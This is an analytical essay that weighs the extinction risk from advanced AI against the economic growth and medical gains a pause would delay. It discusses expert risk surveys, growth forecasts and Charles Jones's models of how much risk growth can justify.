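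The commentator Prakash Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, yet he told Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that the chance of doom by 2050 is "literally zero", because many AIs will compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Competition may well lower the risk, but under the ordinary rules of probability, someone who starts at exactly zero stays there whatever he learns, so his position is unfalsifiable. He also gives a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for silicon, an outcome many of us would call doom.

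### Cowen's argument from uncertainty

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues that nobody knows whether AI is safe. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), a March essay that the Free Press reprinted, he observes that when printing and fossil fuels were new, no one had any real idea what they would change. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction by AI. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a changed but coherent world, so people who keep arguing about the future will talk themselves into pessimism. He also thinks the quiet decades that Americans have known are ending anyway, so the only question is whether Americans get something in return.

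The warning about long arguments is sound. Suppose an argument that AI will cause extinction has nine steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before. The conclusion is then only about 13 per cent likely, though it will seem far more likely to someone who has just agreed with every step. But a 13 per cent chance of extinction is still enormous.

Not knowing which scenario will happen also gives us little information about how likely a catastrophe is. If AI could end humanity in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, every scenario would be very unlikely, but the total risk would be 10 per cent. Ignorance of the distant future also doesn't refute a claim about the near future. A self-described AI optimist commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen* pointed out that engineers can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power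 will do to civilisation.

Cowen also exempts from his agnosticism his own forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. He could not support this forecast by pointing out that fire and printing turned out well, because no historian could record a technology that killed everybody. The historical record would look good whether or not such technologies were possible. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* has the same problem when it suggests that estimates should start from zero because that is the historical rate of human extinction.

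Cowen expects to be asked whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. That answers the case for a permanent halt, which the 2023 letter didn't ask for, but it doesn't show that someone who has to fly should take the first plane. Cowen supports research on alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, and has funded some of it, so even he gives the risk some weight.

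### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two Princeton computer scientists, is the most careful case for discounting catastrophe. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, and its effects to take decades, as theirs did. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products each happen at a different speed. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example. The language model came first, then code editors built on it, and then individuals using those editors to make simple apps. The final stage, in which people reorganise their lives or firms around the technology, takes longest.

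A hospital won't let a model prescribe drugs on the day it passes a medical exam, because its managers first have to run trials, retrain staff and settle who is liable. If AI gains control of important things only that gradually, the early failures are small, and people correct them before the stakes rise. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their argument opposes drastic restraint, not rules in general, and a reviewer for the legal site Jotwell notes that it doesn't extend to laws on the harm AI does now, such as deepfakes.

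AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, including slow diffusion and the idea that people could control advanced AI without first aligning it. The Hugging Face attack supports the critics on one point, that customers' caution can't contain a failure that happens before customers adopt the system. Those agents were in a developer's test, and no hospital or bank had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was the sort of limited, recoverable failure they expect people to learn from, and OpenAI did later hold back its newest model over safety concerns.

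Another reply is that AI's effects can be gradual at first without staying gradual. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual arrival of impacts does not show that AI is normal. It still opposes slowing down, because it holds that AI being so abnormal makes it even more important for the West to stay ahead in defence. So people can agree that AI is uniquely dangerous and still disagree about whether to slow its development.

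*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less about the present than their titles suggest. In a joint article published in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), the two camps agreed that AI works mostly as a normal tool until somebody builds strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They also agreed that AI systems would keep failing at routine real-world jobs through at least 2029. They disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive before institutions have had time to adapt, and whether slow adaptation would hold back its effects.

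### What the experts were asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. The surveys ask how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results were not published until September 2026. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. In the institute's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in its rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

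| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% (mean 18%) | SMARTmania |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
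| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Averaging these figures would be misleading because they cover different outcomes. Everyone might survive a permanent disempowerment, while a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine tenths to rebuild. The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

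Expert surveys are also sensitive to how questions are worded and who answers them, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both among their known weaknesses. In 2023, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116, although the second ought to follow quickly from the first. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the newest survey replied, and it's hard to know whether the worried or the unworried were more likely to answer. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience a slightly altered version of the question, the median answer was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure.

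The estimates that made headlines in September 2026 came from an even more selected group. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports a figure of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no date, and a reported 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. An earlier study with 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 per cent. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but that predictions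 are "all over the place because we are clueless".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that a real 10 per cent risk over a few decades would make the problem a top priority for society, but they deny that anyone has a validated method for estimating the risk. They are right, and this is a good reason not to write a survey median into law. It doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, though, because nobody has validated that estimate either. A government that continues AI development because the estimates are unreliable is still assuming that the risk is tolerable.

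The surveys show that the worry isn't confined to a cult. But the growth argument depends on Δp, the amount by which a delay would lower the risk, and the surveys can't provide it. The closest available figure is the gap between 2 and 10 per cent in the institute's two scenarios. However, a world where AI turns out to be hard to improve differs in many ways from one where governments hold it back for a year, so the eight-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a pause.

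Smaller disasters may provide better evidence. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that we can check whether forecasts of limited losses come true and so learn something about forecasts of larger ones. The institute's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the public gave 35 per cent. If such an event happens early or not at all, we'll have some idea which group's forecasts to trust.

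### Who has to prove what

Cowen thinks the burden of proof falls on people who worry about an AI catastrophe. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argues that they need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor ground this view in political philosophy, writing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

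That principle is attractive, but it also applies to the companies building superintelligence. The belief that superintelligence will be safe is controversial, and if a company acts on it and is wrong, the reasonable people who rejected it die along with everyone else. Véliz similarly objects that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions. A liberal can accept laws against drunk driving, which restrict drivers to protect people who never agreed to the danger. Those laws are easier to justify, though, because we have plenty of statistics on drunk drivers and lack them for superintelligence.

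One side of the debate says there is no evidence of doom, and the other says there is no proof of safety. Both statements can be true whether the risk is one in a million or one in three. The absence of evidence counts against a danger only if the evidence would have turned up by now. A kitchen without smoke is probably not on fire, because a fire would usually produce smoke. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that none has killed anyone. We learn even less from the missing proof of safety, since nobody has such a proof for aspirin or bridges either.

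In other fields, we assign the burden of proof based on which mistake is worse and who holds the information. Prosecutors must prove guilt because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug companies must show that a medicine works because they run the trials and patients can't. AI companies likewise know far more about their models than the public does, which is a reason to make them produce the test results. But it doesn't justify demanding proof that a model can never do harm, which no developer could provide and which would therefore amount to a ban. Stricter restraints should require a stronger case. A plausible danger is enough to justify outside testing, while a worldwide halt with inspectors needs much more.

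### When a small probability should count

Some defenders of AI suspect that the extinction argument would work at any probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007. In a short dialogue Nick Bostrom published in 2009, an unarmed man asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a magical reward. Pascal thinks he is almost certainly lying, so the man raises the reward until even a minuscule chance of it, multiplied by its size, is worth more than the wallet. Pascal then hands the wallet over.

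The same thing can happen to Δp × L. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If L is the eight billion people now alive, the policy saves 0.008 lives on average and is worth adopting only if it costs very little. If L includes 10³⁰ people who might live in the future, the policy saves 10¹⁸ lives on average and would seem to justify almost anything, including a police state. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion reduction from a one-in-a-trillion increase. An accelerationist can make the same kind of argument by claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance that faster AI saves those future people from a comet.

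A small probability is not in itself a reason to dismiss a risk. Aviation regulators ask that catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate that figure from parts they have tested, and they know which changes would lower it. By contrast, in the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money by making an improbable claim about enormous stakes. The victim has no evidence that would look different if the stranger were lying, and no way to reduce the risk except by handing over the money.

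A total risk of 2 or 10 per cent, if it's roughly right, is far too large for the comparison with Pascal, but the comparison might still apply to a particular act of restraint. If one country stopped training large models for a month, nobody could say confidently whether extinction had become more or less likely, and multiplying by the number of future people wouldn't resolve that uncertainty. Someone who wants a longer pause has to explain what researchers would do with the time and why that work would make the next models safer.

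## How much growth AI may bring and what a delay would cost

The loss from a pause depends on how much richer and healthier AI would have made people in the meantime. Forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to a world economy that grows by almost a third every year. The economists behind these forecasts use similar models but disagree, mainly about how much of the work AI will do and how much the work left to people will limit growth.

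### How automation raises growth, and what slows it

Growth economists treat the economy as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. The firm gains almost nothing at first, because the two cost about the same, but the machine then improves much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

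These numbers are less reliable than they look because the two economists used ChatGPT to determine which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

If AI also automates research, growth might feed on itself, because more output could buy more chips to run AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again. Today the supply of human researchers limits this loop, since they can't be manufactured. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as Y = AK^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines (now including artificial workers) and β measures how strongly output rises with K. Growth keeps accelerating if β + λ/φ is greater than 1, where λ/φ measures how far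 extra research effort raises technology after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. An estimate for the United States puts λ/φ at 0.32, so β only needs to exceed 0.68. Economists often assume β is 1, because doubling the number of identical factories should double output.

The main reason for doubt is that output may depend on whatever remains scarce. Jones's favourite illustration, in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger, which a failed rubber seal destroyed in 1986 although its other parts worked. Jones and Tonetti put this "weak link" idea into a formula. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by

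(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, says how easily plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. Suppose AI did all the work that people do at a computer, which the two economists put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output would rise by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75 it would more than triple.

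The history of computing and automation supports the bottleneck argument. Jones observes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) adds that American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year through 150 years of automation, and that AI may be the latest invention to keep it from slowing. Even then, a delay would be costly, because if growth would otherwise fall to 1 per cent, keeping it at 2 is worth about as much as raising it from 2 to 3.

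Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. People had to decide what to do with every earlier machine, so estimates of σ from past data can't settle the disagreement if AI eventually makes those decisions too.

### The low and high forecasts

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known low forecast in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast is among the highest. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts between these two.

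| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | Share of tasks affected times the saving on each | At most 0.66% more productivity over ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | All machines improve as they have across American business | Growth of 2.5% by 2075; incomes 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry | Growth above 6% by 2030 and near 10% by 2040 |
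| Karger and colleagues | Survey of economists | US growth of 2.5%; 3.5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth models in which AI can replace workers | About even odds of growth above 30% a year by 2100 |

Acemoglu's method is the easiest to check. He estimated that within ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks worth 4.6 per cent of the economy and save about 14 per cent on each. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. The calculation leaves out new products and faster research, and its inputs come from studies of early chatbots, so it is better read as an estimate of what the AI of 2023 would add than as an upper limit on what AI could add. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into much the same framework and got about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

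Erdil and Besiroglu reach 30 per cent partly by pricing an artificial worker. If software were as efficient as the human brain, the chips and electricity to match one person would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. A country that invested a fifth of its income could then multiply its workforce fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year without inventing anything else. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by factors of a hundred either way. More importantly, their model rests on the assumption that AI can replace an average worker at everything, which rules out bottlenecks from the start. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn against high confidence and name regulation, land and energy among the possible obstacles.

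Jones and Tonetti are closer to them than "weak links" might suggest. In their fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result means only that the model is no longer a useful guide. In their slow case, whether people keep those tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

The surveyed economists gave the rapid scenario, in which machines outdo people at most tasks, an average probability of 14 per cent. The extra point of annual growth in that scenario would compound, leaving the American economy 25 per cent larger in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. In a later survey, from June and July 2026, the institute's panel of AI experts expected rich countries to be growing by 5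 per cent a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, with one chance in ten of 10 per cent or more. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come, so faster progress won't by itself bring them into agreement.

### What has shown up so far

American output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures reported in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and includes a pandemic. Early in 2026, The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* described the productivity trend as the strongest since the revival of 1997 to 2005, but noted that few firms outside the technology sector were far along with AI and that those few had only early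 signs of benefit. If AI were already lifting the whole economy as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case, growth would have started above 4 per cent.

Profits are also hard to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that profit per unit of output rose by 17.8 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the fastest rise since the end of 2021. The earlier rise happened without generative AI, so the recent one isn't evidence that AI increased profits.

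In software, where AI has spread furthest, Jones puts the productivity gain at 25 per cent as of 2025. Because the industry is 2 per cent of GDP, that is a one-time increase of about half a per cent in national output. Programmers' impressions are a poor guide to such gains. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools are much better now and the 19 per cent figure is surely out of date, but the trial is a good reason to ask for evidence in the form of finished, working software before believing a claim about speed.

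### The cost of a year's delay

Suppose consumption grows at a rate g₀ without AI and g₁ with it, and restraint postpones the change by D years. Consumption at every later date is then lower by the fraction

1 − e^(−(g₁ − g₀)D)

With growth of 2 per cent before AI, the formula gives these losses:

| Growth with AI | Loss at every later date from a one-year delay | How far behind the delayed world runs | Loss after 50 years of a permanent ban |
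|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 4 months | 39% |
| 10% | 8% | 10 months | 98% |
| 30% | 24% | 11 months | over 99.9% |

The world produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a 1 per cent loss would exceed $1 trillion in the first year and grow with the economy. People in the delayed world would stay about 1 per cent poorer, reaching any given standard of living less than a year later. Under a permanent ban, the gap would widen every year until nearly all the benefit was lost. Citing everything AI might ever bring is therefore an argument against a ban, but it greatly overstates the cost of a pause.

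Opponents of restraint can answer that pauses tend to last, and the nuclear industry's history makes this a fair worry. The table can be used to estimate how much it matters. If a one-year pause had a 5 per cent chance of becoming a permanent ban, then with AI growth of 3 per cent the expected loss after 50 years would be about 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Most of that loss would come from the chance of a permanent ban, which is a reason to write an end date into any pause.

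In other respects the table probably overstates the loss from a delay. It assumes that growth jumps on the day AI arrives and that a delay stops all the gains from AI. If only the training of new models paused, firms and hospitals could still learn to use the models they have. If growth speeds up gradually, the loss of income at any date from a one-year delay is roughly the extra annual growth AI would have been providing by then. In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, delaying the whole acceleration by a year would leave incomes in 2075 about half a per cent lower.

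In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay AI's large gains, which need nearly every task automated, but may bring its dangers forward. A criminal needs to break only one link, for instance by using an AI that is excellent at hacking to get into a virology laboratory. If he is right, restraint could give up fairly little growth in the years when it would prevent the most harm.

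### From money to lives

The fact that richer people live longer doesn't tell us how much extra income lengthens life. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston showed that life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries and then levels off. He also found that the whole curve had moved upwards, so that people in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. He attributed only 10 to 25 per cent of the gain between those decades to rising income, and most of the rest to better medicine and public health.

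If we assume, generously, that doubling everyone's income adds four years to the average life, a 1 per cent loss of income would shorten lives by about three weeks. A year's delay would cause a loss of that size if AI lifts growth to 3 per cent. If Preston's fractions apply, the effect of income alone is between two and five days. A few days each for eight billion people is still a large loss, but it is far smaller than the word "murder" suggests.

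So the argument that a delay would lead to many deaths has to rest on medicine, where forecasts are more hopeful but less certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, compared with 79 now. If a one-year delay pushed the whole benefit of rapid progress back by a year, the three diseases would kill about 1.1 million more people in total between now and 2050, which is the difference between the two forecasts for 2050. American life expectancy in 2100 would be about seven weeks shorter, if the gain builds up evenly.

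A million deaths is a serious harm, but the figure rests on a panel's median guesses about 2050. Many panellists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would be the main reason for the fall in deaths, because people already die of these diseases for lack of clinics and money. Human trials also slow drug development. The program AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials still fail, and the trials take years because patients take years to get better or worse. AI that picked the right drugs to test would save a lot of that time, though nobody yet knows how much.

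The growth may also come in countries where it would save fewer lives. By Preston's curve, extra income lengthens life most in poorer countries. The institute's experts thought rapid AI progress would raise growth in rich countries from 2 to 5 per cent, while poorer countries would grow by about 6 per cent, as they did in the 2000s. Some feared that robots would take the factory work that has lifted poor countries out of poverty. The experts also expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat worldwide, however fast AI advances.

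### Who keeps the gains

Andreessen argues in his manifesto that AI will not enrich only its makers, because the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it produces and everyone else gets the rest. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) does support the figure. Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the gain from an innovation at first, and assumed that rivals erode this share by 20 per cent a year. This gives innovators 2.2 per cent of the gain over the life of the innovation, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3.

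The 2.2 per cent covers only profits above the normal return on a risky investment. An investor who earns the normal return on a billion dollars makes a lot of money, but none of it counts towards the figure. The figure is also an average over a whole economy, and Nordhaus noted that drug companies, which have patents, keep much more.

AI companies could keep a larger or smaller share of the value they create than the average innovator. Nordhaus expected internet companies to keep little because information is cheap to copy, and the same is true of open-weight models. A company with the only superintelligence, however, would have no rivals to erode its margin. So far, users seem to get much more value than they pay for. The institute's experts estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to go without for a month, while a standard monthly subscription costs around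 $20. A minority of heavy users raises that average, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Andreessen is broadly right about consumers at present.

The argument is weaker if the 98 per cent is meant to reassure workers. Nordhaus measured what innovators keep and inferred that the rest goes to buyers through lower prices, but he didn't measure wages. A translator who loses her job to AI is worse off even though translations get cheaper. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. Labour's share of output fell to 53 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947, though it had been falling for years before AI could have affected it.

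Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect that, if AI progress is rapid, the richest tenth of American households will hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050. They also expect 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work, down from 62, with AI responsible for about half the fall. Anton Korinek has modelled a more extreme economy that grows by over 18 per cent a year while wages collapse, unless the state redistributes. Jones points out that a world changed this much by AI would have an enormous amount to share out. Voters would still have to make sure it was shared, perhaps against the wishes of the people who own the machines.

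## How much extinction risk growth can justify

To weigh economic growth against extinction risk, economists need a common measure for money and survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses the one governments apply when deciding whether a safer road is worth building. American officials value preventing one death at about $10 million. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so each year of life is valued at about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones writes this multiple as v(c), where c is consumption per person.

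The $10 million figure comes from choices about small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional one-in-10,000 chance of death, they are valuing a life at $10 million. Nobody has observed what people would want to accept a one-in-three chance of their own death, let alone everyone's, so the multiple of six becomes less reliable as the risk grows.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

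In Jones's first model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like and then shut it down for good. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After the shutdown, the survivors consume the same amount every year. Running the AI for one more year therefore raises consumption in every later year by g. But it also takes away, with probability δ, every later year of life, and each of those is worth v(c) years of consumption. The extra year is worth it as long as

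δ × v(c) < g

so people should stop when v(c) = g/δ. They eventually reach that point because v(c) rises as they get richer. They have more to live for, and another dollar matters less to them.

Jones sets the growth rate g at 10 per cent, five times the long-run American rate. If the annual extinction risk δ is 1 per cent, running the AI for a year gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption and loses 6 per cent (1 per cent of six years' consumption), so it is worth starting. If δ is 2 per cent, the loss rises to 12 per cent, and people should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent a year, and we have no method for determining whether the actual risk is above or below that.

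When δ is 1 per cent, the best time to stop depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If γ is 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop AI development after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer.

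### Why the shape of the curve decides the answer

Economists describe how good a life is with a utility function. Jones uses the standard one:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1

He gives death a utility of zero and sets today's average American consumption at c = 1. He then chooses the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six years of that consumption, which makes ū equal to 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2.

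When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, so utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, and the average American already has 6. Doubling consumption adds 0.5 and the next doubling adds 0.25, but utility stays below 7 however much consumption grows. The average American would therefore already have six sevenths of the maximum utility, and would lose all of it by dying.

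The value of life rises much faster with consumption when γ is 2 than when utility is logarithmic. A person with logarithmic utility reaches the stopping point, v(c) = 10, only after log c rises by 4, so consumption must grow 55-fold. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57.

The first model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is turned off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, instead lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. The optimal time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15 if γ is just above 1, and if γ is 2 or 3, it is optimal never to start.

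Economists don't agree on γ. Estimates based on how people's working hours respond to wages tend to be around 1, while those based on the returns investors demand from shares are often far above 3. Jones points out that most macroeconomic research uses values of 1 or more. He finds values of 1 or less unappealing, because they imply that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption.

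The best objection to a ceiling on utility is that economic growth brings new things to buy as well as more of the old ones. Houlden cites Philip Trammell's point that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, who couldn't have bought antibiotics. If so, the ceiling ū should rise over time, and an AI that invents a great deal could raise it quickly. This helps the growth argument, but the case for AI then depends on what AI would invent rather than on how fast incomes grow.

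The value of life also depends on income. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a v(c) of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for growth of 10 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 per cent. People can choose jobs that suit their tolerance for danger, but whoever builds the AI chooses the risk of human extinction for everyone. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones worries that the entrepreneurs building it may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

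### One gamble, taken once

Jones's second model is closer to the usual debate. People either adopt AI for good, with a single chance that it kills everyone at the start, or they never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The model's answer is a cutoff, the largest risk of extinction that is worth taking:

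δ* = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In lecture slides from 2025, Jones gives the cutoff for γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but that figure fits only γ = 3.

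With γ at 2, even infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points. Jones discounts each future year by 2 per cent, half for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for the chance of dying. In units of one year's consumption today, the future is then worth 325 without AI and 342 if AI raises growth to 10 per cent. If AI makes consumption infinite on the first day, the future is worth the maximum of 350, because utility is then 7 for ever and 7 divided by 0.02 is 350. People who already expect 325 should accept at most a one-in-fourteen chance of losing everything to get 350.

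If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7, which would justify an extinction risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent would close half of that gap anyway, after discounting, so the highest justifiable risk is about one in 14.

Small changes in the curve still change the cutoff considerably. With γ at 1.5, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 10 per cent for 10 per cent growth. If γ is 2 but AI's inventions raise the ceiling on utility by a tenth, the cutoff is about 14 per cent. The model gives good reason to doubt that growth alone could justify a risk of one in three, but it can't establish whether the limit is 2 per cent or 14 per cent.

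### Longer lives count for more than money

If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises to 200 years and, with γ at 2, the future is worth 458. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because an extra year adds a whole year's utility however rich a person already is. Jones says that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". To somebody who cares only about how long they will live, dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same loss, so preventing enough cancer deaths can make up for some risk of death from AI.

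If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff with γ at 2 would still be about 26 per cent, so faster growth adds only three points. An advocate of continued development who accepts bounded utility should therefore base the case on medical benefits, as Nick Bostrom does in a 2026 model built around life expectancy.

A doubling of life expectancy is a very large assumption, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts, Americans in 2100 would live only ten years longer with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. With the same proportional gain and the panel's growth forecasts, Jones's model gives cutoffs of about 8 per cent when γ is 2 and 7 per cent when γ is 3. Even these cutoffs are generous, because they are calculated as if all the gains arrive at once.

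AI researchers' latest median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment, 10 per cent, is higher than these cutoffs but well below the 29 per cent cutoff that Jones calculates assuming mortality halves. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the whole decision could depend on how much AI improves medicine.

Giving the future more weight makes people accept less extinction risk if AI doesn't raise life expectancy, but can make them accept far more if it does. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half points, with γ at 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent. The future with AI is then worth about eleven times as much as the future without it, so a one-in-eleven chance of survival is enough to justify the risk.

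The 91 per cent cutoff deserves little weight. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and he picks a discount rate at which the value of this population is close to infinite. When he holds the number of births constant instead, doubling life expectancy doubles the population only once, and the cutoff is 50 per cent. Both calculations also assume that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same reduction in a century or two, AI should be credited only with achieving it sooner.

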